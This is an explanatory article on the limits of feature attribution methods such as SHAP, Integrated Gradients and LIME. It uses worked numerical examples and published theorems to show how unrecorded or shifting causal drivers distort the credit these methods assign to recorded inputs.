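# Limits of feature attribution when relevant drivers are missing or shift over time

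## What feature attribution computes, and how a driver can be missing or shift

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of a statistical or machine-learning model one case at a time. The model takes recorded inputs, such as a loan applicant's age, income and number of open accounts, and returns a number, such as the estimated risk of default. An attribution method then assigns each input a share of that number, called its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that attributions for a loan model show a user how influential each feature was in the decision on a particular applicant.

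A driver is a variable that has a causal effect on the outcome the model predicts. Data sets seldom record every driver, and a driver that had little effect during the years the data cover can have a large effect later. In either case, attribution methods divide the model's output among the recorded inputs.

### The Shapley value

The best-known method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It goes back to cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to models: the inputs take the place of the players and the output takes the place of the proceeds. For input $i$ of a model with $d$ inputs, the SHAP value is

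$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and the coalition $S$ is a set of inputs whose values have already been revealed. The value function $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the values of the inputs in $S$, so the bracket is the change in expected output when input $i$ joins the coalition. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the inputs are revealed in random order. The SHAP value of an input is therefore its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the inputs can be revealed.

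With $d$ inputs, the sum runs over $2^d$ coalitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit of exact computation at about 20 inputs. With more inputs, software samples orders or coalitions, or uses the structure of particular models such as decision trees.

Most of the choices in the method concern the value function. A trained model usually cannot run with an input left blank, so the hidden inputs need substitute values. SHAP software takes these from background data, a set of reference examples that is often a sample of the training data. In the simplest version, it copies the revealed values into each reference example, runs the model on each copy and averages the outputs. When no inputs have been revealed, the result is the average output over the background data.

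In any order of revealing, the steps lead from that average to the actual output, so the attributions must add up to the difference:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output for a reference group. This property is called completeness (Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and other papers call it efficiency). It makes SHAP values easy to present, since the bars of the chart add up. It also means that the whole difference is divided among the recorded inputs, whatever caused it.

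Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies completeness and a few other conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never adds anything. Papers that use SHAP often cite this uniqueness in its favour. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the proof applies only after someone has chosen a value function, and list several choices in use that give very different attributions for the same prediction.

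### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Two choices matter most. Marginal SHAP fills in the hidden inputs without regard to the revealed ones, and conditional SHAP fills them in as the revealed ones would lead one to expect:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the hidden inputs. Suppose that a model uses height and weight, and that one has revealed only that a person is very tall. Marginal SHAP draws the missing weight from the whole population, while conditional SHAP draws it from tall people. The two agree when the inputs are independent. Many papers write "interventional" for marginal and "observational" for conditional.

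Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula and used the marginal one as an approximation, assuming that inputs are independent. The conditional version is harder to compute because, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the conditional distribution is typically unknown and must be estimated. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the marginal formula is the right definition, not an approximation. Their example has two yes-or-no inputs that always take the same value, each with probability one half, and a model that returns the first. When both inputs equal 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Marginal SHAP gives the whole 0.5 to the first input, while conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each. The second input gets a share even though the model ignores it, because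 knowing its value also tells you the value of the first.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues used health-survey records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model uses. But because marginal SHAP ignores how inputs are related, it runs the model on combinations that never occur, where the model's behaviour may be arbitrary.

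Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, split each conditional SHAP value into the effect of setting the input itself and the effect of what its value implies about inputs still hidden.

### A worked example

Suppose a model computes income as education times hours worked, in convenient units. In the background data, education and hours are independent, with averages of 1 and 0.5. The person whose prediction we want to explain has education 1.5 and hours 1, so the model's output is 1.5. The two inputs form four coalitions, including the empty one.

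| Revealed inputs | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| education | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| hours | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| education and hours | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

If education comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.75, a contribution of 0.25. If it comes second, it raises the output from 1 to 1.5, a contribution of 0.5. Its SHAP value is the average of these contributions, 0.375. Hours contribute 0.5 when they come first and 0.75 when they come second, which averages to 0.625. The two SHAP values sum to 1, the difference between this person's output of 1.5 and the average output of 0.5, as completeness requires. Marginal and conditional SHAP values are the same here because the inputs are independent.

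The person is 0.5 above average on both inputs, but hours receive more credit because each extra unit of hours is multiplied by education, which is the larger number. The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a single person with the same education and half the hours, hours would receive 0.75 and education would receive 0, because the two people are equally educated. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar product of two inputs and conclude that both answers are valid, each for its own baseline.

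### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME

Plain gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed them for every pixel of an image and displayed their sizes as a "saliency map". In the income example, the gradient is 1 for education and 1.5 for hours, but these numbers do not split the predicted income among the inputs.

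Gradients also fail where a function flattens out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1 and stays level afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

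$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Completeness also holds here, relative to the output at the baseline. With the background averages as baseline, Integrated Gradients returns 0.375 and 0.625 for the income example, the same as SHAP. The two methods do not always agree. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley rule gives each input half.

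*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches parts of the case on and off, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple linear model to these trials, giving more weight to those close to the original, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that this regression returns SHAP values under one particular choice of weights. LIME's own weights don't produce SHAP values, so its explanations can violate completeness.

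### What caused the output, and what caused the outcome

People use feature attribution to try to answer two causal questions about different systems. One is why the model returned a particular number, and the other is why something happened in the world, such as why a person earns what she does.

Janzing and colleagues separate the causes of a model's output from the causes of the real outcome by distinguishing a feature of a real person from the number someone types into the program. The numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the real features, and this is enough to justify marginal SHAP as a causal account of the computation. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally relevant to the outcome if setting it to different values by intervention changes the outcome's distribution. Anyone with access to a model can rerun it with altered inputs, but learning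 the effect of changing people's schooling takes an experiment or causal assumptions. *cc-Shapley* (2026) similarly notes that data are enough to learn how an outcome varies with observed features, while the effects of interventions are harder to obtain. Sarpong and Commey count confusing the causes of the output with those of the outcome among the major sources of misreading in high-stakes uses.

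Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME attributed the classifier's output to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was informative and useful as an account of the output, but the word is clearly not a cause of a message's subject.

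Some users need to know what drives a model's predictions, while others need to know what drives the outcome in the world. Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan default and let each applicant reset up to ten features to the average, starting with those of highest attribution. Resetting features in the order given by marginal SHAP lowered the predicted risk far more than using the order given by conditional SHAP, as expected when the aim is to change this model's output. In a second test, they built an artificial drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than marginal SHAP did. This suggests that conditional SHAP can help identify drivers in the world, but the test did not cover missing drivers because all 40 genes were among the recorded inputs.

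Michiels and colleagues illustrate the contrast by applying one formula in two settings. The model uses only its first input, which is correlated with the second. In a court, the inputs are previous offences and race, and a defendant is entitled to see that race played no part in the calculation. In a hospital, the inputs are a high heart rate and obesity, and the patient may want to hear about obesity because losing weight could slow the heart. Conditional SHAP assigns credit to obesity, but Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that it does so because the two inputs are correlated in the data. The claim that losing weight would help has to come from medicine.

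The output of a deterministic model is a function $f(x;\theta)$ of only its input values $x$ and its trained weights $\theta$. An omitted driver, meaning one that is not among the inputs, can therefore affect the output only by influencing the values in $x$ or by having influenced $\theta$ through the training data. For example, unrecorded ability may keep people in school longer and also raise their pay, in which case training can assign part of ability's effect to education. If the omitted driver changes while $x$ and $\theta$ stay fixed, the output stays the same even though the real outcome changes.

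### Three ways of being missing

In the most common case, a missing driver is correlated with a recorded input, which then acts as a proxy and carries part of the driver's signal. For example, *Instrumented Common Confounding* (2022) describes ability as a well-known confounder of the effect of education on earnings, meaning that it influences both. Economists have tried to hold ability constant by comparing identical twins with different schooling. According to *Extended Sensitivity Analysis for Heterogeneous Unmeasured Confounding* (2017), this may not fully control for ability, which could be the same in most pairs but differ markedly in a few.

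A driver can also be unrecorded and independent of every input. For example, a model might predict commuting time from distance and hour of departure, but on one day in fifty, a lorry breaks down on the bridge and adds forty minutes to the commute. If the model is fitted to averages, it adds 0.8 minutes to every forecast. On the day of a breakdown, the forecast is about 39 minutes too low, and neither distance nor hour of departure explains the error.

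In the remaining case, the model has the information but the explanation can't express it. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is present in the pixels, but LIME explains an image in terms of patches that are present or absent, and they concede that no list of patches can explain this model. A similar problem arises when the units are single words and the meaning depends on their order, as with sarcasm. Different units might help in these cases, but more data would not.

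### Three ways of shifting

Drivers can also change after training. Ribeiro and colleagues use the general term dataset shift for a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on, and call it particularly hard to detect. They expected explanations to help people find and repair it. How well explanations do this depends on the kind of change. An ice-cream kiosk with a model that predicts daily sales from temperature and day of the week can illustrate the differences.

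Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while their relation to the outcome stays the same. An unusually hot summer has more 30-degree days, but ice cream sales on a 30-degree Saturday are the same as before. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes. For example, if customers start buying iced coffee instead, ice cream sales on a 30-degree Saturday fall.

An emerging factor is a driver that did not exist or had no effect during the training period but affects the outcome later. For example, a rival kiosk might open across the street after training. The training data contain no day with a rival, so even a model with an input for "rival open" could not have learned the rival's effect.

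The boundary between these kinds depends partly on what has been recorded. For recorded inputs $x$ and an unrecorded driver $u$,

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,P(u\mid x).$$

If the rival opens, $P(u\mid x)$ changes, and so does the relation between weather and sales on the left-hand side, even though customers respond to weather and rivals exactly as before. The rival's arrival looks like concept shift to the owner, who records only temperature and weekday, but it would look like covariate shift to someone who had recorded rivals at many kiosks over many years.

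## Theory: where the credit of an unrecorded driver goes

The recorded inputs may predict part of an unrecorded driver's effect. The model learns that part during training, and attribution methods credit it to the recorded inputs. The rest of the effect ends up in the model's errors, which an attribution of the output does not cover.

### What a trained model learns

Sun, Xia and Liu (2024), in *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution*, write the outcome as

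$$y=g(x)+\varepsilon,$$

where $g(x)$ is the joint effect of the recorded inputs $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is the effect of everything unrecorded. Most models that predict a number learn by minimising the average squared error. Among cases with the same recorded inputs, the prediction that minimises this error is their average outcome. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore approaches

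$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=g(x)+\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x].$$

The last term is the average effect of the unrecorded drivers among cases with inputs $x$. If those drivers are unrelated to the recorded inputs, the term is constant and cancels when SHAP subtracts the average output. If more able people stay in school longer, the term rises with education.

SHAP is linear in the model. Each value $v(S)$ is an average of model outputs, and a SHAP value is a weighted sum of such averages, so the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their attributions. Writing $h(x)$ for $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x]$, this gives

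$$\phi_i(f)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(h).$$

Each input receives its own share plus a share of $h$. By completeness, the shares of $h$ add up to $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]$, so together the recorded inputs receive credit for all of the unrecorded effect that they can predict. The remainder, $\varepsilon-\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x]$, averages zero at every $x$ and appears only as residual error.

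Sun and colleagues prove versions of this for conditional SHAP, marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For conditional SHAP, the error in the attribution of input $i$ is

$$\Delta\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x_{S\cup\{i\}}]-\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x_S]\bigr\}.$$

An input gains credit to the extent that revealing it changes the expected value of $\varepsilon$. The formula for marginal SHAP is the same but uses the do-operator, which denotes setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it. This formula makes sense only if the intervention is on the number fed to the model. Entering a higher level of education raises the model's built-in estimate of ability, but in the example, sending someone to school for longer would leave their ability unchanged, and the error would be zero.

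For Integrated Gradients, the error is the difference between the gradients of $f$ and $g$, summed along the path from the baseline to the input. This is the attribution the method would give for $h$ alone, so switching from SHAP to Integrated Gradients does not remove the problem.

The derivation assumes that the unrecorded effect adds to the recorded one, an assumption Sun and colleagues list among their limitations. If a year of schooling raises earnings more for abler people, its effect differs from person to person, and $g$ can represent only an average.

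### A linear example

Suppose that

$$Y=2X+3Z+\text{noise},$$

where $X$ and $Z$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise is independent of both, and $Z$ is unrecorded. If the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ is $\rho$, the expected value of $Z$ given $X$ is $\rho X$, and a model trained on $X$ alone learns a slope of $2+3\rho$.

With a correlation of 0.5, the slope is 3.5. At $X=1$, the attribution to $X$ is also 3.5, of which 2 is the effect of $X$ and 1.5 comes from $Z$. Marginal and conditional SHAP agree here because there is only one input. With a correlation of 0, the attribution is 2, and $Z$ appears only in the residual error. A negative correlation can shrink the attribution or change its sign.

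| Correlation of X and Z | Attribution to X at X = 1 | Part due to X | Part due to Z | Error variance due to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 6.75 |
| −0.8 | −0.4 | 2 | −2.4 | 3.24 |

A user sees only the second column. In the last row, $X$ appears to lower the outcome, although raising $X$ while $Z$ stays the same would increase it.

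The 1.5 in the top row is an average over everyone with $X=1$ and may be far from $Z$'s contribution in any one case. If two people have $X=1$, but one has $Z=2$ and the other has $Z=-1$, their outcomes without noise are 8 and −1. The model returns 3.5 for both, and SHAP gives both the same explanation.

Crediting the 1.5 to $Z$ also assumes that $X$ does not cause $Z$. If $X$ were hours of practice and $Z$ the skill that practice builds, an extra hour would raise the outcome by 3.5, partly through skill. The recorded data on $X$ and $Y$ would look the same either way, so we can't tell the two situations apart from the model or its attributions. The difference doesn't matter for prediction, because 3.5 is the best slope as long as the correlation stays at 0.5.

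When there are several inputs, the unrecorded driver's credit goes to those that help predict it once the others are known, even if they have no effect of their own. Suppose $Y=3Z+\text{noise}$ and the only recorded input is an imperfect measurement of $Z$, with an independent error of variance 1. The fitted slope on this proxy is 1.5. If someone adds a second measurement of the same quality, the slope on each is 1, so the first proxy's slope falls by a third although the proxy itself has not changed.

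SHAP's documentation includes a simulated case in which an unrecorded driver reverses the sign of a feature's credit. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues generated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a model to predict who would renew, leaving out how much each customer needs the product. Customers with greater need renew more often and report more bugs, and they get smaller discounts because the sales staff save larger ones for people who seem uninterested. SHAP gave bug reports positive credit for renewals, although reporting a bug has no effect in the simulation. It gave larger discounts negative credit, although their true effect is slightly positive.

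The model did capture the effect of the regional economy well. In the simulation, the economy is independent of both the other inputs and the unrecorded drivers, and Dillon and colleagues say a causal reading requires both kinds of independence. An analyst can use the data to check independence from the other inputs, but judging independence from unrecorded drivers requires knowledge of the subject.

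### Adding ability to education and hours

Sun and colleagues illustrate their result by extending the income example from the previous section. Ability is uniform between 0 and 1. Education is ability plus an independent term that is also uniform between 0 and 1. Hours are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of both ability and education. Income is the product of education and hours, plus ability. The person has education 1.5 and hours 1, as before, and ability is unrecorded.

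Education is the sum of two terms with the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of it. Someone with education 1.5 has an expected ability of 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the population. The trained model therefore returns education times hours plus half of education.

| Revealed inputs | Expected education × hours | Expected ability | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
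| education | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| hours | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| education and hours | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

Education now contributes 0.5 when it comes first and 0.75 when it comes second, so its SHAP value rises from 0.375 to 0.625. Hours stay at 0.625, so the two inputs now look equally important, even though hours contributed more to the part of income that the two inputs produce. Integrated Gradients, starting from the averages, also gives education 0.625. The paper reports education's SHAP values as 0.625 and 0.875 instead of 0.375 and 0.625, because its table lists the expected product when only hours are known as 0.5, while its own definitions give 1. The increase is 0.25 either way.

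The excess of 0.25 is the average advantage in ability among people with this much education. This person's ability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If it is 0.5, the population average, ability contributed nothing to the difference from the average income, but education still gets the extra 0.25. If it is 1, ability contributed 0.5, of which 0.25 goes to education and 0.25 to the model's error.

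Sun and colleagues measured the size of such errors with real wages, using records of 758 American workers that include an IQ score and a test of knowledge of the world of work. They trained one model with these two ability measures and one without, and compared how much of earnings SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributed to one to five years of education. Leaving out the scores changed the education attribution by 55% to 57% with SHAP and by 47% to 58% with Integrated Gradients. They interpret the result as an overestimate of what education pays.

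Their benchmark is also a set of attributions, from a model that treats test scores as ability. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a worked example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, notes that IQ tests inadvertently measure education as well. If schooling raises the scores, the benchmark's estimate for ability includes some of schooling's effect, and the true error is smaller than 55%.

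In the same example, a check of predictive accuracy would give an analyst little reason to suspect that a driver is missing. The example simulates the hourly wages of 10,000 workers, where a college degree adds 2 units to the wage and ability is correlated with having a degree. A linear regression that includes ability recovers the true effects. Without ability, the regression overstates the effect of a degree, but its R², the share of the variation in wages that its predictions account for, falls only from 0.975 to 0.968. The drop is small because most of the variation comes from work experience and parental wages, which are still in the model.

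### Faithful to the model or to the data

Sun and colleagues count the extra 0.25 as an error because they want attributions to describe how income arises. It is not an error if the attributions are meant to explain why the model returned 2.25, because the model does respond to education that strongly.

Janzing and colleagues hold that explaining a model is a causal question about its inputs alone. Their argument starts from three inputs with a common cause $Z$, which affects the output $Y$ only through those inputs. Observing that the first input has a certain value is evidence about $Z$, and so about the other two inputs. Setting the first input by hand leaves the others as they were, which gives

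$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\,p(x_2,x_3)\,dx_2\,dx_3.$$

This is the marginal formula, which requires no observations of $Z$, so the common cause can be unrecorded. They consider the conditional expectations the wrong target, and wrote the paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating them better.

The argument works for a model because only the inputs can affect its output. It doesn't carry over to the real-world outcome if an omitted driver affects that outcome directly. In the income example, ability raises income in ways that don't pass through education or hours, so averaging over the recorded inputs cannot remove its influence. Marginal SHAP can therefore describe the model exactly and still be wrong about what produces income.

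Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on whether the attributions should be true to the model or true to the data. They recommend marginal SHAP for being true to the model and conditional SHAP for being true to the data. For a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Conditional SHAP spreads credit over correlated inputs, which helps when a researcher wants a list of genes to test and the model uses only one gene from a correlated group.

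Chen and colleagues also found that one can spread the credit during training instead. In their simulated drug response, they replaced the lasso, a regression that tends to keep only a few inputs from a correlated group, with an elastic net, which shares weight among them. Marginal SHAP then recovered more of the true genes than it had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the estimates that conditional SHAP needed took six hours. Whether an attribution is true to the data therefore depends on the model as well as on the version of SHAP.

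Rozenfeld (2024) sides with Janzing and colleagues in a later reply, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. He shows that with two correlated inputs, conditional SHAP equals the average of two attributions, one that assumes the first input causes the second and one that assumes the reverse. He concludes that conditional SHAP wrongly treats correlation as causation. This conclusion is fair if users read conditional SHAP as advice on what to change, but too strong if they read it only as a statement about information, since any Shapley value for two players averages over the two orders in which they can be added.

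Rozenfeld considers marginal SHAP's use of impossible input combinations a practical problem that one can often fix, at least in part. He traces the difficulties of both versions of SHAP to causal information that is in neither the data nor the model, and he expects any method that uses only these two to have problems of some kind.

### Why conditional SHAP cannot credit a driver nobody measured

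Conditional SHAP can credit a variable that the model does not use, but only if the data include that variable. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model that did not use body mass index, conditional SHAP still gave it credit. The health survey had recorded body mass index, so they could compute its share using its sample average and its covariances with the model's four inputs. Including it in the explanation lowered the importance of those four inputs, because completeness fixes the total credit to be divided among the variables.

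In the linear example, suppose the correlation is 0.5 and someone has measured $Z$ but trained the model on $X$ alone. For a person with $X=1$ and $Z=2$, the possible explanations are as follows.

| Model and method | Credit to X | Credit to Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on X and Z, marginal SHAP | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| trained on X alone, marginal SHAP | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| trained on X alone, conditional SHAP with Z added to the explanation | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

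The top row gives the actual effects. In the bottom row, $Z$ gets 1.75 because $Z=2$ would lead one to expect $X=1$, and hence an output of 3.5. The credit reflects how well $Z$ predicts the model's output, not how $Z$ affects $Y$. A variable with the same correlation with $X$ but no effect on $Y$ would also get 1.75.

If nobody has measured $Z$, even this is impossible, because there is no value of $Z$ to reveal for this person and no data from which to estimate what it implies about $X$. The whole 3.5 goes to $X$. With more inputs, conditional SHAP can spread the credit of $Z$ differently among them, but $Z$ cannot appear in the explanation.

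Conditional SHAP is more useful for a recorded variable that was deliberately kept out of a model, such as race. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to detect whether a model depends on a sensitive attribute through other inputs, and add that analyzing correlations could do the same.

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) describes an open debate about whether to include variables that a model ignores, even when they are recorded. Its example is a model that adds two yes-or-no inputs, one of which always equals a third variable that causes it. When both inputs equal 1 and each has an average of one half, conditional SHAP gives each of them 0.5. If the explanation also includes the cause, the input it determines shares its credit equally with the cause, so each gets 0.25, while the other input keeps 0.5. The two inputs no longer look equally important, although the model and the person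 are the same. Leaving out the cause also has a drawback, because someone who wants to change the input it determines would need to know about it.

A method designed for confounding has the same limit. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the bias in a group comparison among the recorded variables responsible for it. It measures that bias relative to a comparison that adjusts for all recorded variables, so an unrecorded confounder receives no share and the total excludes any bias it causes.

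### An indirect cause can outrank all the direct ones

An omitted driver can distort the size of an attribution. Rankings of inputs by attribution are no more reliable than sizes as a guide to causes, even when every driver is recorded. Ma and Tourani (2020) proved this in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* for Shapley values that divide a model's predictive performance, rather than a single output, among its inputs.

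Their theorem concerns the Markov boundary of an outcome, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting it. Under standard assumptions about how the data reflect the causal structure, this set consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. They prove that a single variable outside the Markov boundary can have a larger Shapley value than all the variables inside it put together.

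The proof is an example with four variables, which can be pictured as a dial, two switches and a lamp. The dial has four equally likely positions, one for each combination of the two switches, and it sets each switch correctly 95% of the time. The lamp is on 90% of the time when the switches are in the same position, and 5% or 15% of the time when they differ. The switches directly cause the lamp's state and form its Markov boundary. The dial affects the lamp only through the switches.

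Without any information, a guess about whether the lamp is on is right half the time. Knowing one switch raises this only to 52.5% (the paper misprints it as 0.0525), because the lamp depends on whether the two switches agree. Knowing the dial raises it to about 82%, since the dial nearly determines both switches. Knowing both switches raises it to 90%, and adding the dial doesn't improve on that. The Shapley values divide the total gain of 0.4 into 0.2194 for the dial and 0.0903 for each switch. The dial gets more credit than both switches together, although it is an indirect cause and they are the direct ones.

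Ma and Tourani describe their theorems as possibility results and leave open how often this happens in real data. *cc-Shapley* reports a related failure in constructed and real data. Attributions based only on observed relations can flip a feature's relevance from positive to negative, and the paper's method requires causal knowledge to correct this.

In a second example by Ma and Tourani, three independent causes, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each add to the outcome $T$ and to a by-product $S$, with separate noise in $T$ and $S$. The by-product is neither a cause nor an effect of $T$. The Shapley values divide the R² of a linear regression. With all four inputs recorded, $S$ gets 0.255 and each cause gets 0.165. The paper's intermediate figures are enough to calculate how these values change as the causes drop out of the data.

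| Recorded inputs | Credit to S | Credit to each recorded cause | Total R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and S | 0.255 | 0.165 | 0.750 |
| A, B and S | 0.340 | 0.142 | 0.625 |
| A and S | 0.448 | 0.135 | 0.583 |
| S | 0.563 | none recorded | 0.563 |

Each time a cause goes unrecorded, the total falls and the credit of $S$ rises. The causes that remain in the data also lose credit, because $S$ now provides information that nothing else in the data does. With no causes recorded, $S$ has more than twice its original credit, although changing $S$ would not change $T$.

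## Theory: what attributions leave undetermined when every input is recorded

Even when a data set includes every driver, an attribution may not show how the model behaves near the case it explains. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models, a positive attribution from SHAP or Integrated Gradients does not reliably mean that raising the input would raise the output, nor does one near zero reliably mean that the input doesn't matter. People often draw both conclusions. For example, the paper cites research on cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

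### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a bank's model returns the probability that a loan will be approved, and an applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would help her. She has the attributions but can't run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues treat her problem as a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the output rises with the credit score near her current score, and the alternative is that it falls there. Her test can be any rule $h$ that turns the attributions $\Phi(f)$ into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

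Specificity is the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Since she doesn't know which model the bank uses, both are calculated for the least favourable model:

$$\text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f)).$$

Here $\mathcal F_0$ contains the models that fit the null hypothesis and $\mathcal F_1$ those that fit the alternative. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. Always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Any fixed guess that ignores the attributions yields two numbers that add up to 1, so a useful test needs a higher total. The theorem rules this out for every attribution method that is complete and linear:

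$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}.$$

Completeness is the adding-up property from the first section. Linearity applies to models that are sums of separate functions, one for each input. Each input must get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP can break linearity when inputs are correlated, because it can credit an input that the model ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

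The theorem also assumes that the background data has some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a single training example there is enough. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Large enough neural networks can do this if they are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

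### Why opposite models can share an attribution

With a single input, completeness alone fixes the attribution:

$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Bending the function outside the neighbourhood changes the average on the right but not the behaviour near $x$. A steep enough bend can produce any attribution. With several inputs, linearity allows the same construction for each input separately.

Suppose $f(x)=x^2-x$ and the background values of $x$ are about 0.775 and −0.775, equally likely. These values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, so the average output is 0.6. The output at $x=1$ is 0, so the attribution there is −0.6. But the slope at $x=1$ is +1, and raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11.

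Adding the term $b\max(0,\,0.9-x)$ changes nothing near the case, because the term is zero from 0.9 upwards. But it lowers the attribution by its average over the background data, which is $0.9b$.

| Model | Slope at x = 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| x² − x | +1 | −0.6 |
| x² − x − (4/3) max(0, 0.9 − x) | +1 | +0.6 |
| 1 − x | −1 | −1 |
| 1 − x − (4/9) max(0, 0.9 − x) | −1 | −0.6 |

The first and last models both have an attribution of −0.6, but one rises at $x=1$ and the other falls. A test that uses only the attribution therefore rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $h$ for both. Its specificity is then at most $1-h$ and its sensitivity at most $h$, which proves the inequality.

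The gradient immediately distinguishes these models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output responds to an input if the neighbourhood is small enough. Complete and linear methods can do no better than chance at that task, because distant background data affect their attributions however small the neighbourhood is.

### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem is about the worst case, but the paper also has a proposition about averages. It covers models of the form $ax^n-x$, explained at $x=1$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. According to the proposition, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these models whenever the background average of $X^n$ is between 0.5 and 1.

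The proof in the appendix also assumes that the background average of $X$ is zero, which the proposition does not state. Under this assumption, the sign is wrong when $a$ lies between $1/n$ and $1/(1-\mathbb{E}[X^n])$. This range always includes 0.5 to 2, where a standard normal variable falls 28.6% of the time.

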